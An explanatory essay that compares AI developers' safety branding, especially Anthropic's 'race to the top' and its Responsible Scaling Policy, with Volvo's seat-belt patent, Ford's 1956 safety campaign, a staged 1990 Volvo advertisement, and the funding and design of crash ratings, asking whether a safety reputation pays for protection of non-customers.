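# AI developers' safety branding compared with Volvo and car crash ratings

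## What it means to sell safety, and why AI developers are compared with carmakers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them also market themselves as careful. They advertise systems that make fewer things up, publish safety tests, and occasionally hold a model back. A company has a safety brand if it uses this kind of reputation to win customers, investors or staff. The most familiar safety brand belongs to Volvo, the Swedish carmaker. Cars are a natural comparison for AI because carmakers have sold safety for decades and outside testers publish crash ratings, which score how well a car protects people in standard tests.

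A safety brand costs money to maintain and may bring money in. A company can spend that income on making the product safer for its customers, or on work that mostly benefits people who never bought it. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because the worst accidents that developers themselves describe would also harm people who aren't their customers.

### The claim that safety sells

Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that safety is good for business in a Stanford business school interview that McDowell (2026) published in June. Asked how a safety company handles the tension between safety and revenue, she replied that the two conflict less than people expect. She said most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and do not ask for a model that hallucinates more (makes up more information) or gives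 more harmful answers.

Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has a larger aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them.

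The idea of a "race to the top" is older than the phrase. In a March 2022 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei said the company was giving away software tools and about 15 hours of lecture videos alongside its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because it hoped other organizations would adopt the work and expand on it. This version of the idea did not involve customers. The phrase was in use by July 2023, when Dario Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the safety measures in Claude 2 contributed to a "race to the top".

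Commercial competition soon became part of the idea. In September 2023 Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). The company hoped that if other labs adopted the same standard, competitive incentives would directly drive work on safety problems. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported Dario Amodei's argument that how the company competes in the market could set off the race. Anthropic's values page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, describes building trustworthy systems as a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

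Dario Amodei (2026) gave the fullest account in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the race means showing that responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread it, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract talented people and push rivals to follow, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. The market-like force he describes at length is recruitment, while he mentions customers in only one sentence, which begins with "sometimes".

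The brother and sister are making different claims. Hers is that customers want safe models and financially reward the company that supplies them. His is mostly about imitation, which does not require a sale because a rival can copy a published technique for free. Companies could keep copying one another's safety practices even if customers paid for very little safety. But the essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that creating pressure to be safer is different from making sure nobody acts unsafely, and notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. It also grants that Anthropic does not seem to have claimed that the race would be enough.

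### Two comparisons with cars

Anthropic has compared AI with cars for two different audiences. In 2023, Dario Amodei told senators that the AI models of the near future would be like cars or airplanes, which are powerful and very useful but lethal if badly designed or misused. He concluded that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before release. But he said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, far behind the testing of cars and aircraft, and that it was hard to learn what bad behavior a model was capable of without first releasing it widely.

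The other audience was business customers. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it assured them that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or interrupt the service. It compared the policy to the testing and safety design that car and aviation companies do before a product goes on sale, which it said ultimately benefits customers.

The comparison with carmakers is a slightly odd fit, because the same announcement says that the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to create biological weapons. A crash test mainly shows a buyer how well a car protects the people inside it. Testing whether a model can help terrorists protects their potential victims, but a firm that uses Claude to summarize contracts would get the same summaries whether or not Anthropic had run the test. The comparison does not explain how preventing harm to the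 public benefits the customer.

### From a safety claim to a safety budget

For a safety brand to pay for protection against that sort of harm, five things have to happen in a row.

1. The company makes a safety claim, one definite enough to be wrong. Daniela Amodei made one in February 2024, in Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), when she said that Claude had the lowest hallucination rate on the market.
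2. Buyers can check the claim, through their own use of the product or through a tester they trust.
3. Buyers pay more, or switch from a rival, because of it. Liking safety is not sufficient here. A customer can prefer the safer model and still buy the cheaper or cleverer one.
4. Some of the resulting revenue reaches a safety budget, when it could have gone to chips, salaries or advertising.
5. The budget covers harms to outsiders, and not only harms to the customers who supplied the money.

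Any of these can fail even when the ones before it hold, and the losses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for safety brings in an extra $100 million a year, that the company spends a tenth of this on safety work, and that a tenth of that spending protects people who aren't its customers. The brand then succeeds commercially but contributes $1 million a year to protecting everyone else.

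A developer whose founders worry about catastrophe might fund research on it regardless of what customers think, using investors' money if necessary. A large budget for such research is therefore weak evidence that customers paid for it. Spending that rises when customers start to care about safety, or falls when they stop, would be better evidence.

### Three kinds of safety

Much of the confusion about selling safety comes from how much the word "safety" covers. In the interview that McDowell published, Daniela Amodei used it for preventing chemical and biological weapons and cyberwarfare, and also for child safety, users' wellbeing, misinformation and election integrity. Her examples of what businesses want were about avoiding hallucinations and harmful answers to the customer's own questions, so her evidence that safety sells covers only a small part of what she means by the word.

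Visible product safety is safety that protects the buyer and that the buyer can observe or compare before purchase or soon after. An airbag, for example, is listed on a car's specification sheet and protects the person who paid for it. The equivalent for AI is a lower rate of hallucination. Daniela Amodei told the audience at Stanford eCorner that reducing this rate was the most common request about model quality from Anthropic's customers, and that it mattered a lot in insurance, healthcare and legal services. A law firm that files a brief citing an invented case has an immediate problem of its own, and it can find out how often a model invents cases by looking up the ones it cites.

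Third-party safety protects people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. A hood that gives way when it strikes a pedestrian does nothing for the driver. Likewise, a safeguard that stops customers from using a model to break into other people's computers protects the owners of those computers. Honest customers gain little from it directly, and it may inconvenience them if the model sometimes refuses legitimate security work.

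Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent very large harms from AI, such as loss of control of a system or its use in mass-casualty attacks. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) described the scale of these harms as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. In one study, which Dario Amodei described to the Senate, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts spent six months examining whether AI models could supply the difficult steps in causing harm with biology, the ones that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models two or three years later would fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

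Cars have no close match for this, because a single crash kills a handful of people at most. The nearest equivalent is probably research on how to stop an attacker from using a corrupted software update to take control of every connected car of one make at once. Such research would benefit everyone on the road as well as the owners of those cars.

### What buyers can see, and what they have reason to pay for

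Two ideas from economics suggest that the market will treat these kinds of safety differently.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. In another invented example, a safety feature adds $10 to the cost of a car. Over the car's life, it spares the owner $2 of expected harm and spares strangers $30. The feature is well worth having because it prevents $32 of harm for $10. But an owner who considers only personal risk will pay at most $2 for it, so a carmaker that fits it anyway loses $8 on every car. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Daniela Amodei applied the same concept to social media. She said its founders were building toward growth and did not intend to cause eating disorders in teenage girls. She imagined going back to ask them to think through the "unintended externalities" first.

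Real buyers are a little less selfish than the ones in the example. Some people pay extra to protect strangers, and a business may avoid a supplier whose product could embarrass it. The argument implies only that buyers will pay too little for the safety of outsiders.

Even though customers would be among the victims of a catastrophe, each does best by letting others pay for protection against it. One customer's purchase hardly changes the odds, and the protection reaches everyone, including people who bought from a careless rival.

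The second idea is the credence quality, which buyers cannot judge even after use and must take on trust or from a tester. A driver can judge a car's legroom in the showroom and its fuel consumption after a few weeks, but most owners never find out how well it protects them in a crash. Even someone who survives a crash unhurt cannot tell how another car would have done. Hallucination falls somewhere in between, since users can check an answer but will never notice the errors in answers nobody checks. Whether an AI model would help a terrorist with a biological weapon is a credence quality in the strict sense, because ordinary customers have no safe way to find out and no reason to try.

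A trusted tester can help a lot with credence qualities but much less with externalities. If someone published a reliable score for how well each developer guards against catastrophe, buyers would know which company was the most careful, but they would still need a reason to pay it more.

### Why the link to outsiders is in dispute

Few people dispute that businesses prefer a model that does not invent things, but there is disagreement about whether the money earned by selling such a model ends up protecting people who are not customers.

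The best argument that it does rests on shared techniques. In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei remarked that without the simplest safety work, models do not do the task their makers intend. His Senate testimony gives the example of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow an explicit set of principles. Amodei listed reducing bias and improving factual accuracy among its purposes, and Anthropic had also used it to make models less likely to answer dangerous requests about biology. He also suggested that the best approach to long-term risks might be indirect, using nearer problems as practice. If that is right, a customer who pays for a reliable model also unintentionally pays for some protection against catastrophe.

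But commercial demand helps safety only where the same techniques serve both. In the 2022 interview, Amodei added that there are many subtler safety problems beyond the simple ones. A customer's wish for accurate summaries gives a developer no reason to spend six months with biosecurity experts or to delay a finished model. Daniela Amodei told a student interviewer on the podcast McDowell produces that safety and business were completely aligned until recently. Now, she said, capabilities are growing so fast that "the tension is about time", because customers want a new model while Anthropic wants longer to study its risks. Her example was a model the company had held back because of its potential for cyberattacks, and she said it was uncomfortable to tell customers this.

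A company can also spend on outsiders simply because its leaders choose to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that adds a social mission to an ordinary company, and Daniela Amodei said at Stanford eCorner that this gives it some protection from shareholder lawsuits if it decides not to release a model. When the spending is the leaders' choice, revenue pays for the research, but revenue from any other product would do so equally well. The customers have not asked for the research, and a rival with the same customers but different leaders could leave it out.

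Dario Amodei accepts that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real", and he says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, customers are probably not already paying for everything the company does in the name of safety. The sacrifices fit better with a strategy in which a company gives up sales now and later wins them back through its reputation for having done so. This strategy would require buyers to remember the sacrifice, believe it was genuine, and care about the strangers it protected.

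## How Volvo built a safety brand and what the brand paid for

The best-known sacrifice in the history of car safety is Volvo's decision to let rivals use its patented seat belt. Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, had worked on ejection seats at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, published for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo's president at the time, Gunnar Engellau, had a personal reason to want a better belt, because a relative of his had died in a road accident partly due to shortcomings in the two-point belt.

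The two-point belt Volvo was working with ran diagonally across the chest, and its buckle sat at ribcage height, where it could damage soft organs in a crash. Bohlin added a strap across the hips and anchored both straps low beside the seat, forming a V that pointed at the floor. The belt held the pelvis and the ribcage, stayed in place under load, and could be fastened with one hand. Others had already tried three-point belts, including a Y-shaped design called the Griswold, and Volvo credits Bohlin more for better geometry than for new technology.

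Volvo applied for a patent in 1958. The first car with the belt, a PV544, went to its buyer on August 13, 1959, and the US patent application followed four days later, according to TheCollector's *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?* The US patent was granted in July 1962. Volvo fitted the belt as standard in the Nordic countries from 1959 and in the United States from 1963, and says it opened the patent to all carmakers immediately.

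### How many lives the belt saved

Volvo's estimates of the lives saved differ. The anniversary account puts the number at "many hundreds of thousands" since the 1960s, while Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* puts it at a million or more. The larger figure seems to be older, since a dealer's history, University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, traces it to an estimate Volvo made in 2002, when Bohlin died. None of the three explains how Volvo arrived at its number.

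A total of that size is believable for seat belts in general. The same dealer's page cites an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that belts save more than 11,000 lives a year in the United States alone. But Volvo saved far fewer people by giving the design away than belts have saved overall. Estimating how many would require knowing what other carmakers would have fitted if Volvo had charged for the design, and how much later. US patents at the time lasted 17 years from grant, so everyone in the United States could have used Bohlin's belt for free from 1979 anyway. Volvo's decision mattered most in the 1960s and 1970s, when many drivers didn't fasten their belts.

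### Engineering first, advertising later

Volvo's safety engineering seems to have come before its safety marketing. The company was fitting anchor points for front belts in 1957 and the three-point belt two years later, even though its customers were skeptical. Scali, McCabe, Sloves, the New York agency behind Volvo's best-known American advertising, took on the account in about 1967. By then Volvo already had safety features to advertise, and it kept adding more, including standard headrests in 1970 and later a side-impact protection system.

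Volvo also set up an accident research team in 1970 to investigate real collisions involving its cars and record them in a database for its designers. A rival could not get this evidence just by buying a Volvo and taking it apart.

This history comes mostly from Volvo, which has an obvious interest in saying that its engineers led and its advertisers followed. One detail in the anniversary account is harder to explain as brand-building. Volvo's dealers gave Bohlin an award for the seat, not the belt, as the feature that had done most for sales in 1964, when the belt had been on sale in the United States for about a year.

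It is hard to tell from Volvo's sales whether safety sold its cars. Volvo Cars' *Sales volumes* gives a worldwide total of 710,042 cars for 2025, down 7% from 2024 and under 1% of the world market, so the most famous safety brand in the industry belongs to one of its smaller companies. In the United States, sales fell 3% to 121,607. RTÉ's *Volvo Cars sales rise 2% in December* attributes the company's difficulties that year to tariffs, fierce competition and a slowdown in the market for electric cars, none of which has much to do with safety. A reputation for safety might still have let Volvo charge more per car, or survive at a size where other carmakers failed, but sales volumes can't show either effect.

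### Did Ford's safety campaign fail?

Ford's experience is closer to an experiment, because Ford started promoting safety suddenly and stopped within months. In September 1955 it launched its 1956 models with a safety package called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass were standard, while lap belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety.

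By January 1956 Chevrolet was pulling ahead, and Ford's management told its publicists to go back to promoting styling and performance. The industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on one of the advertisements by The Henry Ford, a museum.

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, argued that the industry had it wrong. Sales fell in 1956 for everyone, and Ford's share of new registrations actually rose:

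| Share of new US car registrations | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford managed this in a year when Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own. The safety options also sold well. Ford announced in November 1956 that 45% of buyers had ordered the padding and one in seven had ordered belts, compared with 4% for power steering in its first year. (Curbside Classic, an enthusiasts' site, gives 43% for the padding, and Ronan elsewhere gives 11.2% for the belts.) Robert McNamara, the Ford executive who had championed the campaign, told Congress that the company had expected far less demand and could not get enough buckles.

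This is good evidence that the campaign did not drive customers away. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* agrees, and adds that the features stayed on sale at least through the 1959 model year. The evidence that safety attracted customers is much weaker. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with about 200,000 extra sales. McNamara also released a survey in which 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford. Since 14% of the Ford division's 1.47 million customers is about 206,000, both claims may well come from the same survey. Some of those buyers would also have bought a Ford anyway.

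The option sales also look less impressive given the low prices. Padding cost $16, so it is not surprising that more buyers chose it than an automatic transmission. Belts added about $9, and around six in seven buyers still turned them down. Ford supplied both options at cost, so even a buyer who paid for safety contributed nothing to Ford's next round of crash research, unless the belts were the reason for buying the car.

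Ford's rivals responded. General Motors (GM) had said it would not offer belts, but changed its mind by late fall 1955. This was the kind of race to the top Dario Amodei describes, but it went wrong. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt in early 1956, 26 failed, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, both GM makes. GM had matched Ford's offer of belts but not the protection they gave, and customers in a showroom could not tell the difference.

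The other problem was pressure from GM. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom Ronan cites, wrote that GM executives contacted their counterparts at Ford, several of whom used to work for GM, and objected that talk of collisions would put people off driving. Nobody has settled how much this contributed to Ford's retreat. Executives who had disliked the campaign from the start would have had reason enough to drop it after the weak sales year.

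Ronan goes further and calculates that Ford's reversal led to 200,000 deaths over ten years. The figure is Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, multiplied by ten. It assumes that a longer advertising campaign would have immediately put belts in every car in the country and persuaded everyone to wear them. Nash, another carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

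### What Volvo sold and what it gave away

Most of what Volvo spent on safety protected the people who bought its cars. This spending included belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns, a strong passenger compartment and airbags. It also included most of the accident research team's work, since the team investigated crashed Volvos to build better ones.

Volvo gave away its seat belt patent and, much later, its safety research. In 2019 it launched the E.V.A. Initiative ("Equal Vehicles for All"), which opened a library of that research to the public, with particular attention to injuries that women suffer more often than men. Most of the people who benefit from the patent and the research ride in other companies' cars.

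Volvo may have given up the patent out of sincere concern for safety, and Engellau's family history makes that plausible. But it also gave up little, because customers were resisting the belt, and exclusive rights to a feature that buyers don't want are not worth much. If every carmaker fitted the same belt, drivers would come to see it as normal, and Volvo would no longer stand out for its awkward straps. If Volvo had charged for the design, rivals unwilling to pay could have used a different one. Volvo also kept its head start and the experience of the people who had developed the belt.

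Sharing the patent has also been very good publicity, and the publicity has outlasted any license fees, which would have stopped when the patent expired. More than sixty years later, Volvo still tells customers on its *Safety is in our DNA* page that sharing the patent helped save over a million lives.

Outsiders are also more likely to believe shared research. In 1955 Ford offered a large donation to Cornell University's study of crash injuries, but the study's director refused it because money from one company might make the results look biased. Ford's safety engineer then arranged for the director to approach the other carmakers. Chrysler matched Ford's grant, and the two companies contributed $600,000 over three years, half the project's budget. GM declined. Ronan's account suggests that its engineers simply didn't want outsiders involved in car design, though GM's cars would also benefit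 from the findings whether or not it paid.

With these gifts, Volvo helped people who were not its customers. But Bohlin designed the belt to protect people in Volvos, and sharing it extended a benefit that Volvo's own buyers already had. An AI developer that published a method for reducing hallucinations would be doing much the same. The open patent is poor evidence that a safety brand will lead a company to fund research that doesn't benefit its buyers. Even Volvo's later pedestrian airbag, which protects people outside the car, was a product feature rather than a research program.

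### Zero deaths and a speed limit

Volvo's most ambitious safety claim was Vision 2020, the aim that by 2020 nobody would die or suffer serious injury in a new Volvo. In 2019 Volvo Cars conceded that technology alone would not get it to zero, and announced it would limit the top speed of all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph). It introduced the limit in 2020 as promised, together with a key that lets owners set a lower maximum before lending out the car. Volvo Cars described these measures as helping to close "the remaining gap" to zero, which suggests it had not reached its target.

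Vision 2020 was specific enough that it could turn out to be false, which is unusual for a safety slogan. It was also very difficult for people outside Volvo to check. They would have needed records of serious injuries from every country where Volvo sells cars, and a rule for how long a Volvo counts as new.

Of the two, the speed cap is the more interesting example of what a safety brand makes possible, because it restricts the buyer and some of the benefit goes to other road users. Volvo said it would go ahead "even if this means losing potential customers", in a statement quoted by InsideEVs. But it chose the number with customers in mind. Auto Express reported that German rivals such as BMW and Audi commonly limited their cars to 155 mph, and that Volvo feared its customers would desert it if it set the cap at the national speed limit. The 112 mph cap is far above the legal limit in almost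 every country, so hardly any buyers lose speed they could lawfully use, except on unrestricted stretches of German autobahn. The cap also does nothing about speeding in towns, where pedestrians are. Volvo was willing to annoy a few customers for the sake of safety, but it set the cap well above the level at which it expected to lose many.

### The monster-truck advertisement

In October 1990, Volvo began running a commercial on American cable television in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars. It crushed the roof of every car except a Volvo 240 station wagon. In a print version, Volvo called the wagon a car "you can believe in".

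After a tip, investigators for Texas attorney general Jim Mattox found that the crew had rigged the demonstration. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reported that the filming took place in Austin in June, at an event staged to look like a public car-crushing contest. The crew reinforced the roofs of three second-hand Volvos, first with wood and later with steel, and removed roof supports from the other cars so that they would collapse easily.

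Volvo withdrew the advertisements within about a month of the first broadcast, agreed to reimburse Texas $316,250 for the investigation, and bought space in 19 Texas newspapers and two national ones to apologize. A senior vice president said the company had learned of the alterations only about a week earlier, and that the commercial dramatized a real event in Vermont in 1988. Mattox replied that labeling it a dramatization would not have made it legal.

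It remained unclear who had approved the changes. Volvo blamed the ad agency and the production company, though its officials also said the crew had altered the cars for safety reasons. The ad agency denied approving anything, then resigned the account, which was worth $40 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later imposed penalties of $150,000 each on Volvo and the ad agency. The FTC had set a precedent in 1961 by ruling against a commercial in which shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, according to the National Law Review.

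Volvo's payments to the two regulators totaled $466,250, a little over 1% of one year's spending on the advertising account. A fine of that size would not deter a company that expected a faked ad to sell many cars. The embarrassment probably mattered more, and it hurt Volvo more than it would have hurt a company that had never asked people to trust it.

It is less reassuring that regulators depended on a tip to discover the fraud. Viewers could not tell from the film that there was steel in the roof, and owners were never going to test the claim themselves, so without the tip the commercial could have run for as long as Volvo liked. A rule against faked demonstrations is also narrow, because it prohibits altering the car but still lets a company choose which honest test to film.

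Volvo did just that the following year. For its next crash commercial, the production company had crew members sign statements that they had used no tricks. It also hired two Los Angeles Dodgers employees, who normally timed fastballs with radar guns, to confirm that the cars were traveling at 30 mph. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, was unimpressed. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Volvo Makes Smash Return*) that most government tests used 35 mph, and that Volvo had shown a car being hit from behind when side crashes killed three times as many people. He wanted carmakers to submit all their safety claims to an independent firm for verification.

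## How crash ratings made safety something buyers could compare

Independent testing of the kind Ditlow wanted already existed for cars, though not for advertisements. NHTSA had been crashing new models and publishing the results since the late 1970s. *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) dates its New Car Assessment Program to 1978 and notes that it was not part of regulation, so a carmaker could keep selling a car however badly it did in the tests. The program relied on customers to put pressure on carmakers. Jack Gillis, who worked on it from the start, recalled in Consumer Federation of America's *New Government Auto Safety Ratings Will Bring About Safer Vehicles* (2015) that its staff expected people to "vote with their dollars" once they knew one car was demonstrably safer than another.

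After NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, began rating cars in 1995, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results in 1997.

### Who pays for the tests

Taxpayers fund NHTSA's crash-test program, which was small for a long time. In the early 1990s NHTSA tested about 37 new vehicles a year, and in 1991 Congress told it to publicize the results more widely. NHTSA introduced the five-star scale in 1993, according to CarGurus' *What You Need to Know About Crash Tests*.

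More than 100 insurance companies fund IIHS, each in proportion to its premiums. IIHS's *Membership* page says that these companies write 94% of the private car liability premiums in the United States.

Insurers have a good reason to fund crash tests. They pay for repairs, injuries and deaths, so milder crashes save them money, at least until competition brings premiums down. Liability policies also pay the people a customer injures, which gives insurers some financial interest in strangers' safety that car buyers lack. But an insurer that paid for the tests alone would gain little, because its rivals' claims would fall just as much. Splitting the bill across nearly the whole industry mostly solves this problem.

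Euro NCAP had more mixed backers. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) lists the founders as the AA itself, a British motoring organization, along with the British, Swedish and Dutch governments and the FIA, which governs world motorsport and also represents ordinary motorists. According to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, the FIA became interested after the drivers Ayrton Senna and Roland Ratzenberger died at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix. Its leader, Max Mosley, persuaded the organization to fund crash tests of road cars, partly because he worried that politicians might ban motor racing after another disaster and a contribution to road safety would help justify the sport.

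### From a wrecked car to a grade

The small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, is a good example of how a rating comes about.

IIHS mostly picks big sellers to test and usually skips expensive niche models and anything over 5,000 pounds, though manufacturers can nominate a car, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Crash test* (2017). It buys the cars from dealers like any other customer, as IIHS's *About our tests* explains. This keeps carmakers from secretly reinforcing the cars to be tested. If a manufacturer requested the test, it reimburses IIHS for the car. For some tests, IIHS also lets carmakers submit their own results for verification, which is cheaper but gives less protection against reinforced cars.

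The car then travels at 40 mph into a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier that hits only the outer 25% of its front end on the driver's side. This imitates clipping a tree, a pole or the corner of another car. In most cars, the main crush zones, which crumple to absorb energy, are in the middle half of the front. A small overlap crash misses them, so the force goes into the front wheel and can push it back into the footwell.

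NHTSA's frontal test uses the full width of the car's front at 35 mph, which is harder on the belts and airbags. IIHS's older moderate overlap test uses 40% of the width and a barrier that deforms. Both IIHS tests are harder on the car's structure.

A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) lists 32 measurements from the dummy's sensors, including head acceleration, neck force and chest compression. Cutoffs determine each reading's grade. If the crash pushes the dummy's breastbone in by 50 mm or less, for example, the reading is good. Up to 60 mm is acceptable, up to 75 mm is marginal, and anything more is poor. Each region of the body gets the grade of its worst reading.

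Good readings from a crash-test dummy show only that a person of the same size, in the same position, would probably have been all right. Engineers therefore also measure how far parts of the cabin moved and watch high-speed film to see whether the dummy nearly hit something. Greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees marks whatever they touched.

Finally, IIHS converts the component grades into demerits and adds them up:

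| Demerits for each component | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Structure of the car; thigh and hip; restraints and dummy movement | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Leg and foot | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 3 demerits earns a good rating, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. A poor result for the head or chest is enough by itself to give a car a poor overall rating. A car with a poor result only for the legs and feet would have 4 demerits and be rated acceptable.

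*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) explains that before 2011, NHTSA's frontal star rating depended on only two readings, one for the head and one for the chest, which NHTSA combined into an overall chance of serious injury. NHTSA then added more readings and made the thresholds stricter.

All these scores have important limits. The National Academies pointed out that testers crash only one car of each model because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the score would vary if they crashed another of the same model. Frontal ratings also aren't comparable between light and heavy cars. A heavy car hits the barrier with more energy than a light one, and if both get the same grade, the heavy one will usually protect its occupants better on the road.

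Grades also hide differences between cars. A car with 4 demerits gets the same rating as one with 9, but a different rating from one with 3. Liu and colleagues found that some measurements in IIHS's side test clustered just on the better side of a cutoff, as you would expect if engineers were designing cars to get a better grade. They estimated that publishing a continuous score would lead buyers to choose safer cars and prevent about 1,850 deaths a year in the United States, provided carmakers did not respond by investing much less in safety.

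### The dealer surveys

IIHS published its first small overlap results in August 2012, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. The ratings differed in ways few buyers could have guessed from price or brand. Claims Journal (2012) reported that only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 earned good ratings, while the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among four cars rated poor.

IIHS then surveyed 206 Volvo dealerships. Its *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) says that S60 sales rose 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after, and sales of all Volvos rose 18%. IIHS president Adrian Lund said "Safety sells," the opposite of what the industry had concluded from Ford's 1956 campaign.

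The second survey was better because it included a car that did badly. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, compared the Subaru Forester, which earned a good rating in May 2013, with the Jeep Patriot, which earned a poor one. Interviewers telephoned 275 dealers for each brand. Among Subaru dealers, 75% said more people were interested in the Forester, and 77% said at least some customers had mentioned the crash tests as a reason for considering a Subaru. Both figures were 12% for Jeep. Most of the dealers also gave sales numbers for three weeks:

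| Sales reported by dealers | Week before | Week of release | Week after | Change, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,203 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subarus | 2,727 | 2,592 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 398 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeeps | 1,888 | 1,808 | 1,906 | +1% |

More than half of the extra Subarus were models other than the Forester, which did only about five percentage points better than the rest of the range. This could be a halo effect, in which one good rating improves the reputation of the whole brand. Discounts could also explain it, because the last of the three weeks included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many American dealers cut prices. Jeep sales barely moved over the same weekend, which makes discounts a less likely explanation unless Subaru dealers were offering better deals.

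The dealers' recollections are weaker evidence than their sales. The interviews took place between three and ten weeks after the sales in question and lasted about five minutes. Among Subaru's representatives, 93% had heard about the Forester's good rating, but only 38% of Jeep's knew about the Patriot's poor one. A salesman who has been showing customers a good crash rating all month will naturally remember conversations about crash ratings, including some he started. Jeep dealers even recalled 11% more inquiries about the Patriot after its poor result, so either their memories were unreliable or inquiries were rising anyway. IIHS, which paid for both surveys and employed Cicchino, also wanted to show that its ratings matter.

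The crash test results reached an estimated television audience of 63 million, and press coverage tended to single out the Jeep Patriot as a poor performer. Yet only 5% of Jeep dealers in the survey could recall a customer having second thoughts about the brand because of crash tests. If that is right, bad ratings do little to deter buyers with other priorities, even though good ratings attract buyers who care about safety.

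### What an award is worth

The best estimate of how buyers respond comes from *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association. It studies the Top Safety Pick awards, which IIHS gives to cars that do well across its tests. IIHS changes the requirements most years, so the same grades can earn a car the award in one year but not in another. The 2018 award, for instance, required at least an acceptable grade on a test that didn't count toward the 2017 award. These changes are useful because safer cars may be better in other ways too, which would make a simple comparison of sales between winners and losers misleading.

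Duong and Scott used these changes and Texas car registrations from 2014 to 2019 to separate the effect of the award from the effect of the car. They found that an award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to between 0.66% and 0.67%. This includes the effect of any advertising of the award by carmakers and dealers, so it is a good measure of what an award is worth to a carmaker, though not of how many people look up ratings for themselves.

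If a model sold 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each (both invented figures), 11% more sales would be worth $22 million a year, and its maker could justify spending up to about that much to win the award and keep it. But most of the extra sales would presumably come from rivals, so the advantage would disappear once every competing model had the same award. Testers then have to introduce harder tests if they want carmakers to keep improving. IIHS stopped testing roof strength in 2022 because almost every car was earning a good rating.

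However, *Crash test dummies*, a study of IIHS tests broadcast on NBC's *Dateline*, found no effect on market shares or stock prices, even though injury claims closely tracked the ratings within each class of car. It suggests the way the tests were presented as one explanation. Buyers may also be influenced less by a frightening film on television than by an award a dealer can point to when they are about to buy.

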